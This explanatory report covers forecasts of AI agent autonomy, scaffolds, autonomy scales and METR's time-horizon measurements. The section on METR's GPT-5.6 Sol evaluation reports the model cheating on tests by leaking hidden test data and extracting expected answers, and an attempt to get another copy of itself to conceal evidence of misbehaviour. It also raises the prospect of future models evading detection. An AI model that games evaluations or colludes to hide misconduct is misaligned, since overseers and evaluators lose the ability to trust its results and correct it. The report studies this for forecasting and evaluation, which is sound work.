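# Forecasting how autonomous AI agents will become

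## What autonomy and architecture mean for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. A chatbot answers a question with text and stops, but the same model used as an agent can run a command, read the output, edit a file and run the command again, and it may continue for hours before returning a result. An agent's autonomy is the degree to which it works without human direction or approval. Agents are completing longer tasks with less human help, and forecasts of agent autonomy estimate how far that will go.

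People in the field have never quite agreed on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and choice of tools. OpenAI's definition is awkward for forecasters because it partly settles in advance how independent agents are. Another definition describes an agent as running "tools in a loop" to achieve a goal. It was already popular, particularly at Anthropic, when the software developer Willison, who had earlier collected 211 definitions on Twitter, adopted it in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025). This definition leaves open how independent the agent is and whether a person or another agent sets the goal.

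### One agent loop, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a small job from start to finish. A programmer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file of login code.

The request goes first to the scaffold, the program that runs a model as an agent (many engineers call it a harness). The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the request, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model can only produce text, so it cannot run anything itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's coding agent, the model's output is either a final response or a request for a tool call. Here the model first requests a test run. The scaffold runs the tests, adds the result (three failures) to the prompt and sends everything back. The model then requests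 the contents of two files. On the third pass it requests an edit and another test run, and this time the tests pass. Its fourth output is a sentence reporting the fix, with no tool call, so the loop ends.

Within a job, the agent's memory is mostly this growing prompt. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can process in one call, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. The scaffold then replaces the older material with a summary. Instructions from early in the job can be lost, so Anthropic advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the scaffold inserts into every request. Willison notes that keeping memory after the job ends usually takes another set of tools.

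For a bigger job, the model can request a tool that starts a subagent, another agent that the first one directs. In Anthropic's kit, the subagent begins with a fresh conversation that contains none of the parent agent's earlier steps, and it returns only its final response. This saves space in the parent's prompt, but someone who reads only the parent's history sees just a summary of the subagent's work.

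A loop can also stop because it reaches a limit on steps or spending, though Anthropic's kit sets neither by default. A limit of two tool-using steps would have halted the login job before the edit. The scaffold also checks each tool call the model requests, and can run it, refuse it or ask a person to decide. Developers choose how strict this check is. With the same model, one setting lets the agent explore and plan but sends every file edit to a person for approval, while another runs nearly everything without asking.

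### Architecture and ecosystem

Architecture is everything developers build around the model: tools, memory, planning loops, checks and other agents. The scaffold is the part that keeps the loop running. Architecture determines which actions an agent can take and what information it keeps from one step to the next, so two products with the same model can differ greatly in what they get done.

The agent ecosystem is wider still, and includes the models, scaffolds, tool providers, protocols, users and other agents that deployed agents depend on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Almost all of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a new release, an outage or a price rise at one of three companies can change what many products can do. Twenty of the agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a shared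 standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

Control over these agents can be divided among several parties. OpenAI supplies both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent, but HubSpot, which sells business software, runs a platform where customers configure agents that use OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will find for these agents, and the customers have no way to inspect the models. An agent's autonomy can therefore change without any one party deciding that it should.

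### Autonomy handled, granted and exercised

Forecasts often run together three quantities: the autonomy a system can handle, the autonomy people grant it, and the autonomy it exercises.

An employee may be capable of signing off a purchase and still need a manager's permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI agents in a governance scheme for the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent is technically able to do, which sets a ceiling on what it may be allowed to do. They then decide how much to allow, based on the possible damage, whether anyone can undo the agent's actions, and who is accountable for them. The company applied the scheme to one of its own data-engineering agents, which received a high rating for capability and a lower one for permission.

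Deciding what an agent is allowed to do requires care because instructions are different from enforced permissions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a general-purpose model instructed to act as a research analyst. The instructions influence the model's behaviour, but if its tools allow, it may still be able to construct an order and request its execution.

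Exercised autonomy is how independently an agent acts in actual use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes it as the joint result of the model, the user and the product's design. An agent may still stop to ask which of two approaches to take, even when the user has switched off every approval prompt. Exercised autonomy can also exceed what people granted, if an agent finds a way round a restriction.

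Each kind of evidence tends to capture one of the three. Timed tests help show what agents can handle. They usually report a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. Permission settings show how much autonomy people grant, and usage logs show how much agents exercise. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy a model could handle and the autonomy it gets. This gap matters a lot for forecasting because, if it is large, agents at work could become more autonomous for some time with no further progress in models. Test results could also improve without agents at work becoming more autonomous.

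### Five roles for the user

The best-known scale of granted autonomy is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines five levels by the role left to the user and illustrates them all with the same desk research task, a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| User's role | How the research gets done | What the user controls |
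|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans the work, finds the reports and opens the data. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and offers code completions. | The whole workflow. The agent does not act until the user invokes it or accepts a suggestion. |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data. | The user can change the agent's work directly or take it over at any time. |
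| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the research. It asks which literature deserves more attention and runs its references past the user. | The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over. |
| 4. Approver | The agent picks the sources, the datasets and the report format. It turns to the user for a login, a key to an analysis tool or a yes to the format. | The user approves or rejects, and can list beforehand which actions need approval. |
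| 5. Observer | The agent researches, analyses, writes and polishes the report alone, working round whatever blocks it. | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

All five rows describe an agent with the same model, tools and computer. This illustrates the paper's argument that capability does not determine autonomy. The same agent can operate at any of the five levels, so the level is a design decision. An agent with little capability can also be highly autonomous. For example, one that can only call a calculator may run in the background all day with nobody watching.

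Products on the market fit this fairly well. Staufer and colleagues placed chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5, although most of these products used the same few model families. They placed business agents at levels 1 to 2 while a customer was designing them and often at levels 3 to 5 once they were running. The team based its ratings on public documents and demonstrations and did not test the agents' behaviour, but differences between models cannot easily explain such a wide spread.

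The argument shows that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, but capability will probably affect those choices over several years. Someone who has approved an agent's requests two hundred times in a row has a good reason to turn the prompts off. So capability and autonomy can be separable in any one product and still rise together across the industry, and forecasters mostly care about the industry-wide trend.

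Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure the level. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user, then allows approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent passes. The agent's level is the least help it needs to pass. But an agent can fail the first round because it is not capable enough or because its developers made it wait for approval, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

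### A scale built on what the agent does

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars into a scale of how much an agent can do without its principal (the person or group directing it). The scale runs from A.0 to A.5. An A.0 system can act only as its principal dictates. An A.1 system can carry out one automated task, and an A.2 system can carry out several while the principal stands ready to take control. An A.3 system handles most tasks but needs input for critical decisions. An A.4 system does everything alone in certain circumstances and has human oversight in others, and an A.5 system needs no oversight or control in any circumstances.

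A coding agent that could finish most jobs alone might work in a company that insists on approving every action. It would rate A.3 or higher on the scale based on what it can do, but near the bottom of the scale based on the user's role. Both ratings are right, because the first scale mostly measures how much autonomy a system can handle and the second measures how much its designers grant.

The scales also number their levels differently. Staufer and colleagues treat A.3 as equivalent to level 2 on Feng's user-role scale. Lassiter and Bent describe a third scale, from Morris and colleagues, in which the AI is a consultant at level 2, whereas on Feng's scale the human is the consultant, at level 3. A prediction that agents will "reach level 4" by some date therefore means very little unless the forecaster names the scale.

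### Oversight

Oversight is people's ability, with or without automated help, to see what agents do and to correct or stop them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that an agent gains autonomy only as outside direction or oversight becomes weaker or less frequent. Anthropic argues that people can oversee agents effectively without approving each action, as long as they are in a position to step in when it matters.

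Some of this disagreement disappears when we distinguish interventions (human corrections, approvals or interruptions while an agent is working) from the ability to intervene. Someone who never approves actions, but watches a clear live record and has a working stop button, may have more oversight than someone who repeatedly clicks "approve" without reading. Feng and colleagues raise this concern about rubber-stamping for their own level 4. The number of approvals is therefore weak evidence of oversight. The ability to intervene also depends on having a way to stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, and on some business platforms the only option was to halt every agent at once.

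Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which in a team of agents can be another agent. A subagent that waits for its parent's approval therefore qualifies for level 4 even if no human sees the request for approval.

### Doubling time

Forecasts of autonomy usually state growth as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double if it grows exponentially. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best agents can finish one-hour tasks today and eight-hour tasks in 18 months. That is three doublings in 18 months, so the doubling time is six months. In general, the doubling time is the elapsed time divided by the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor.

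Small errors in the estimated doubling time quickly become large errors in the forecast. Starting from eight-hour tasks, a six-month doubling time gives 32-hour tasks after a year, a four-month doubling time gives 64-hour tasks, and a nine-month doubling time gives tasks of about 20 hours. After three years, the four-month and nine-month doubling times give 4,096 hours and 128 hours, a 32-fold difference. These calculations also assume exponential growth, which two data points can't establish, since any two points yield a doubling time even if the curve is about to flatten.

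### Three claims that can fail separately

"Agents will keep getting more autonomous, thanks to better architecture, in every kind of work" sounds like one prediction, but it contains three.

The first claim is that agents' autonomy will keep rising. Forecasters need to specify which kind of autonomy they mean, because the amount agents can handle might level off while the amount people grant them is still catching up.

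The second is that architecture causes a growing share of the rise. This could be false even if the rise continues, for instance if better models take over the work that planning loops and checks used to do. The share is also hard to state because it can depend on which change is counted first. In the invented example, suppose the new model in the old architecture manages four-hour tasks. If the model is counted first, it contributed two of the three doublings and the architecture contributed one. Now suppose the old model in the new architecture still manages only one-hour tasks. If the architecture is counted first, it contributed nothing until the better model arrived. The architecture's share is therefore somewhere between zero and a third, and finding that range requires testing all four combinations of model and architecture. To show that the share is growing, someone has to repeat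 the tests later.

The third claim is that the rise holds across domains. Software suits agents unusually well because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic says that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort, which could slow the growth of trust. It leaves open whether adoption in those fields will follow the same path as in software. This affects how much autonomy people will grant agents. Whether agents can handle long tasks in those fields is a separate question that evidence from coding cannot settle.

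## Timed tests of the tasks agents can finish

The best-known evidence on how much autonomy agents can handle comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, and its chart of horizons against model release dates is now the usual starting point for arguments about how fast agents are improving. People often misread the chart, so this section explains how METR produces a single point on it.

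### How METR measures a time horizon

METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current figures. The method starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. One of the harder tasks in the original suite, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes in *The latest AI scaling graph*, is to write code that processes payments from different time zones and currencies without counting any twice. The specification runs to 3,000 words, and human experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes to complete the task.

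To measure how long each task takes a person, METR hires skilled professionals who average about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, so one very slow attempt distorts it less than it would an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked.

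METR next chooses a scaffold for the model using a small, separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on every task in the main suite. The suite currently has 228 tasks, so this takes nearly 1,400 runs. Software and human reviewers check the runs for cheating. The whole process usually takes at least a week or two.

Agents usually succeed on tasks of a minute or two and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to this decline, which gives a predicted chance of success for every task length. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from ten hours to twenty. Written as odds, the curve is quite simple:

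odds of success = (H ÷ t)^k

Here t is how long the task takes a human, H is the 50% time horizon, and k is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds of success are 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives odds of 4 to 1.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour time horizon describes a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person, so an agent with that horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they write code in one go and need to look up less. News coverage often mistakes the time horizon for the agent's own working time. For example, gentic.news described METR's test as measuring how long a model can operate autonomously before its performance degrades or it needs human help.

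An agent can also run for longer without doing a harder task. An agent that solves a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row may run for days, but METR would call this a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could each solve one problem. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

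METR's human testers start out knowing nothing about the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An expert in the field might need much less time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique by Naam from November 2026, mentions estimates that the gap is as much as tenfold. At that extreme, a task that METR counts as 12 hours would take the person who normally does it little more than an hour.

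The 50% is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can differ greatly from one task to the next. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its horizon at the time of 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again after a failure would therefore often not help, and users can't tell from the horizon which third a new task belongs to.

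### From 50% to 95%

Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised probably wants better than 50% odds of success. The curve can also be used to estimate how long a task agents can finish at higher success rates, and those tasks are much shorter.

METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, or 720 minutes. If the curve passes through 80% at 70 minutes, where the odds of success are 4 to 1, then k has to be about 0.6, since 720 ÷ 70 is about 10.3 and 10.3 to the power 0.6 is roughly 4. A 95% chance of success means odds of 19 to 1. Putting 19 into the formula and solving for t gives a 95% horizon that would be only about 5 minutes.

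The same calculation for other models gives varied results. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply just under 4 minutes at 95%. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, its 95% horizon would be about 50 minutes.

A model with about seven times GPT-5's horizon at 50% thus appears to have about 14 times its horizon at 95%. The two ratios differ because of k, which is hard to estimate well. If the 50% horizon stays at 12 hours, raising k from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the 95% horizon from about 5 minutes to about 18.

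This is one reason to treat such figures as calculated rather than measured. METR does not publish horizons at very high success rates. It says an accurate figure for 99% would require many more tasks, and these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. It also says the result would be far more sensitive to choices of method and to broken tasks. For example, if three of the 228 tasks were impossible because of a bug, even a perfect agent would score below 99% on the suite.

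Another problem with the 5-minute figure is that METR's curve assumes a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a flexible curve. Difficulty rose nearly linearly over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 5-minute and 25-minute tasks are apparently about equally hard for AI. If that is right, an agent that reaches 95% at any length in this range is close to 95% at all of them, and the exact length at which the curve crosses 95% carries little information.

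### Marcus's objection

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the excitement that followed the Mythos Preview result. He calls a 50% success rate a low bar and says the main problem with generative AI has always been reliability, which a chart of 50% horizons does not address. He argues that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% success, and more at 95%, despite claims that Mythos had "broken" the chart by solving nearly all of them. He adds that nobody knows whether the curves for 95% or 99% will keep rising, because there is no data at those levels.

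METR responds to the general point by saying that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so it expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If this is right, the objection changes a forecast's dates more than its direction. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about two and a half doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. If horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimates they have since 2023, the 80% horizon reaches any given length ten or eleven months after the 50% horizon. By the same reasoning, the implied 95% horizon is nearly two years behind.

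The reply depends on k staying roughly the same from one generation of models to the next. If newer agents were improving mainly by sometimes solving very long tasks, while still making silly mistakes on short ones, the 50% horizon would grow faster than the horizons at higher success rates. This does not seem to have happened at 80%. In less than a year, between GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew almost tenfold (from 25 minutes to 4 hours) and the 50% horizon grew at least sevenfold. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but the 80% horizon has clearly kept up with the 50% horizon.

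There is no comparable evidence at 95%, and Marcus has a point here that METR's reply does not fully answer. A company that can easily check an agent's output might accept a 50% success rate, since it can throw away the failures. A company that can't will want a rate closer to 95% or 99% before it stops supervising the agent. So METR can't measure accurately at the success rates that matter most for how much autonomy people grant agents.

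### How fast horizons have grown

METR's original chart, published in March 2025, showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with a larger set of tasks. The table gives the 50% horizons of several leading models, with METR's 95% confidence intervals. METR published the figures up to Opus 4.5 in January 2026 and corrected an error in its curve fitting that March, so its current values for those models may differ somewhat.

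| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
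| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Growth since 2023 has been faster than the seven-month doubling. With the new tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023. For models released since 2024, it estimated 89 days. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, restates the recent pace as roughly tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

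Part of this speed-up comes from a change in the tasks. METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53. This shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, from 165 days to 131, with mostly the same models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better, but says its tasks probably come from a slightly different spread of difficulty. The new estimate is within the old one's interval of 129 to 211 days.

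Fithian's flat stretch may explain some more of it. The best models' horizons rose from about 4 minutes in 2023 to about an hour in early 2025, mostly through the range where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Fithian points out that going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modest improvement in the models could have produced a large increase in their horizons.

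Growth didn't slow once horizons passed 30 minutes, as it should have if that were the full explanation. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 1 hour to 5 hours 20 minutes in nine months, doubling in a little under four months. That's only two models, but there is no sign of a slowdown in the later results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview either. The fast growth looks real, and the main uncertainty is whether a doubling takes three months or five.

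### Whether the human times can be trusted

The whole scale depends on how long humans take to do the tasks. Marcus argued in 2025 that rating a problem's difficulty by the time an expert needs is a flawed premise. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the people METR timed were a very small, biased group drawn from METR's own peers. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

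These complaints are serious for anyone who wants to know what a 12-hour horizon means, but they matter less for the growth rate. If METR's testers all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon on the chart would be twice as long as it should be, and the doubling time would be the same.

METR treats the human time for each task as if it were known exactly, even when it rests on one or two attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from the end of November, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. If the human times were consistently off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out failed human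 attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias that could affect the doubling time. METR may have given its harder tasks to its stronger testers. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and real growth has been faster than the chart suggests. METR would have to release more data to settle this.

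So errors in the timing affect the estimated growth rate less than a change in the tasks does. This matters because METR has had to keep changing the tasks.

### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. By early 2026, METR had too few tasks that models usually failed. A model that solves nearly everything in the suite might have a horizon of 20 hours or 100 hours, and the results would look much the same.

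The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. This made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and the rest had estimated times. The newest models are being tested on these long tasks, so the best-known points on the chart depend heavily on estimates of how long the work would take a person.

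Opus 4.6 arrived less than three months after Opus 4.5, and the interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from about 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. It quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally either in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), but she counted the result as evidence that her own forecast had been too cautious.

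When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* points out that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. "16 hours or more" is therefore best read as meaning that Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what the tasks can reliably measure.

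Using the 80% horizon may partly avoid the headroom problem Marcus raised. For the same model, it was about 4 hours, a length at which METR has many more tasks and better data on how long humans take. A few odd results on long tasks can still skew it, because METR fits one curve to all the results. But for the newest models it is probably the better number to follow.

The obvious solution is to add longer tasks, but this is expensive. One attempt at a 40-hour task takes a skilled professional a full working week, and METR wants several successful attempts at each task, while some people will fail. Meanwhile, the horizon may double in about four months.

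### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that was affected by both the shortage of long tasks and the model's cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests used for scoring. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had run on the same simple scaffold.

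METR then had to decide what to do with those runs, and calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference depends entirely on the scoring rule. At a doubling time of 131 days, that difference equals some 20 months of progress. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

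None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure probably understates what the model can do, because it might also have managed the task without the shortcut. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. It also biases the estimate unless the model cheats equally often on tasks it could solve and tasks it couldn't. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs leaves out mostly failures and makes the estimate too high.

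METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to assess one model, but it's a little circular for forecasting, because each new model's horizon is supposed to test whether the trend is continuing, and METR used the trend to help interpret the measurement. If the model had been a large jump, it would have been hard to detect with this evaluation.

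METR thinks a model's rate of cheating also depends on the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of each task. The standard rule only works on cheating that somebody notices, so an undetected cheat counts as a success. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment, and that incidents inside OpenAI included an attempt to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that this behaviour was so overt and that OpenAI had caught and shared it. It would be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible problems, because that model might have learned to evade detection. If it had, its undetected cheating would lengthen its measured time horizon and the result would look cleaner.

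OpenAI gave METR access to the model under a non-disclosure agreement and had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Why measurement is getting harder

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update to its measurements of abilities that matter for automating AI research and development. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than anything in the original suite.

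The results differed sharply by kind of task. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially on tasks where a program can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were weaker on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

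This fits what METR had found inside AI companies earlier in the year. According to its *June 2026 progress report*, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating what an adversary would do.

The way companies train their models plausibly explains this pattern. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check thousands of attempts automatically. It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where nobody can quickly judge an attempt. The same difficulty makes these tasks hard for METR to use in a test. A program can score a thousand coding runs overnight, but a person has to read each proposed evaluation and decide whether it's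 useful, and another person may disagree.

The time horizon on automatically scored tasks could therefore keep doubling while agents remain poor at deciding what is worth doing. Agents would still be able to work much more autonomously, but mainly on tasks that someone else has specified. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative evaluations, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thinks researchers need to do much more work on them.

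Some of the figures circulating for the strongest recent models do not come from timed tests. Naam reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd converted a score on one of Anthropic's internal capability indexes into a task length. The conversion assumes that the old relationship between index scores and horizons still holds at lengths where METR's original suite has hardly any tasks.

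METR has also tried a measure that doesn't use task lengths. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the human is better value above it. Because the measure is based on how much improvement the money buys, it doesn't need a pass mark, and agents can't run out of tasks to pass the way they have with the time horizon.

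METR first measured expenditure horizons on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a further 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5's apparent gains were random noise. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%.

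These results are modest for models that came after Opus 4.6, which had a 12-hour horizon. The contest is a single task, the starting point was already highly optimised, and METR stresses that its figure for human costs is very uncertain. The contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. In METR's original suite, by contrast, someone has already confirmed that each task has a solution and written a program to check for it.

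## Experiments that change the architecture and keep the model

METR measures each time horizon on its chart with a model running in a particular scaffold. If a company releases a new model and a new scaffold together, and its agent starts finishing longer tasks, the chart can't show which of the two produced the gain. To attribute any of the gain to architecture, researchers have to test the same model on the same tasks and change only what surrounds it.

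### Four combinations of model and scaffold

Suppose a company tests an old and a new model on 100 tasks, each in a simple scaffold and in an elaborate one. These numbers are invented:

| | Simple scaffold | Elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 tasks solved | 40 tasks solved |
| New model | 55 tasks solved | 75 tasks solved |

Moving from the old model in the simple scaffold to the new model in the elaborate one adds 45 tasks. The new model alone adds 25 and the elaborate scaffold alone adds 10. The remaining 10 come from the interaction between the two changes, since the elaborate scaffold adds 10 tasks with the old model and 20 with the new one.

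For a forecaster, the interaction may be the most important of the three numbers. If the new model had solved 57 tasks in the elaborate scaffold instead of 75, the scaffold would have added only 2 tasks to its score, and the interaction would be minus 8. That would suggest architecture matters less as models improve. Someone who has seen only the top-left and bottom-right results can't tell whether the interaction is positive or negative.

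Real experiments use bigger grids. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They then split each score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

A model's effect is the difference between its average score across all scaffolds and the overall average, and a scaffold's effect is calculated the same way. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

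Those shares depend on which models are in the grid. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice between comparable frontier models. It cites SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test on which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, than in that scaffold.

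Both findings can be right. A company choosing between rival models of similar strength should probably pay close attention to the scaffold. A forecaster explaining why agents went from tasks of minutes to tasks of hours is comparing models that differ enormously, so the model likely accounts for a much larger share of that change.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR runs most of its time horizon tests in two scaffolds of its own. Some people suspect that this understates what agents can do, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into their own products, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR tested whether agents do better in those products.

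The simpler of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, is a bare agent loop. In the other, Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy before every action, several subagents propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then executes only the highest-rated one. Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but it can start subagents to search code or plan. Both products come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds.

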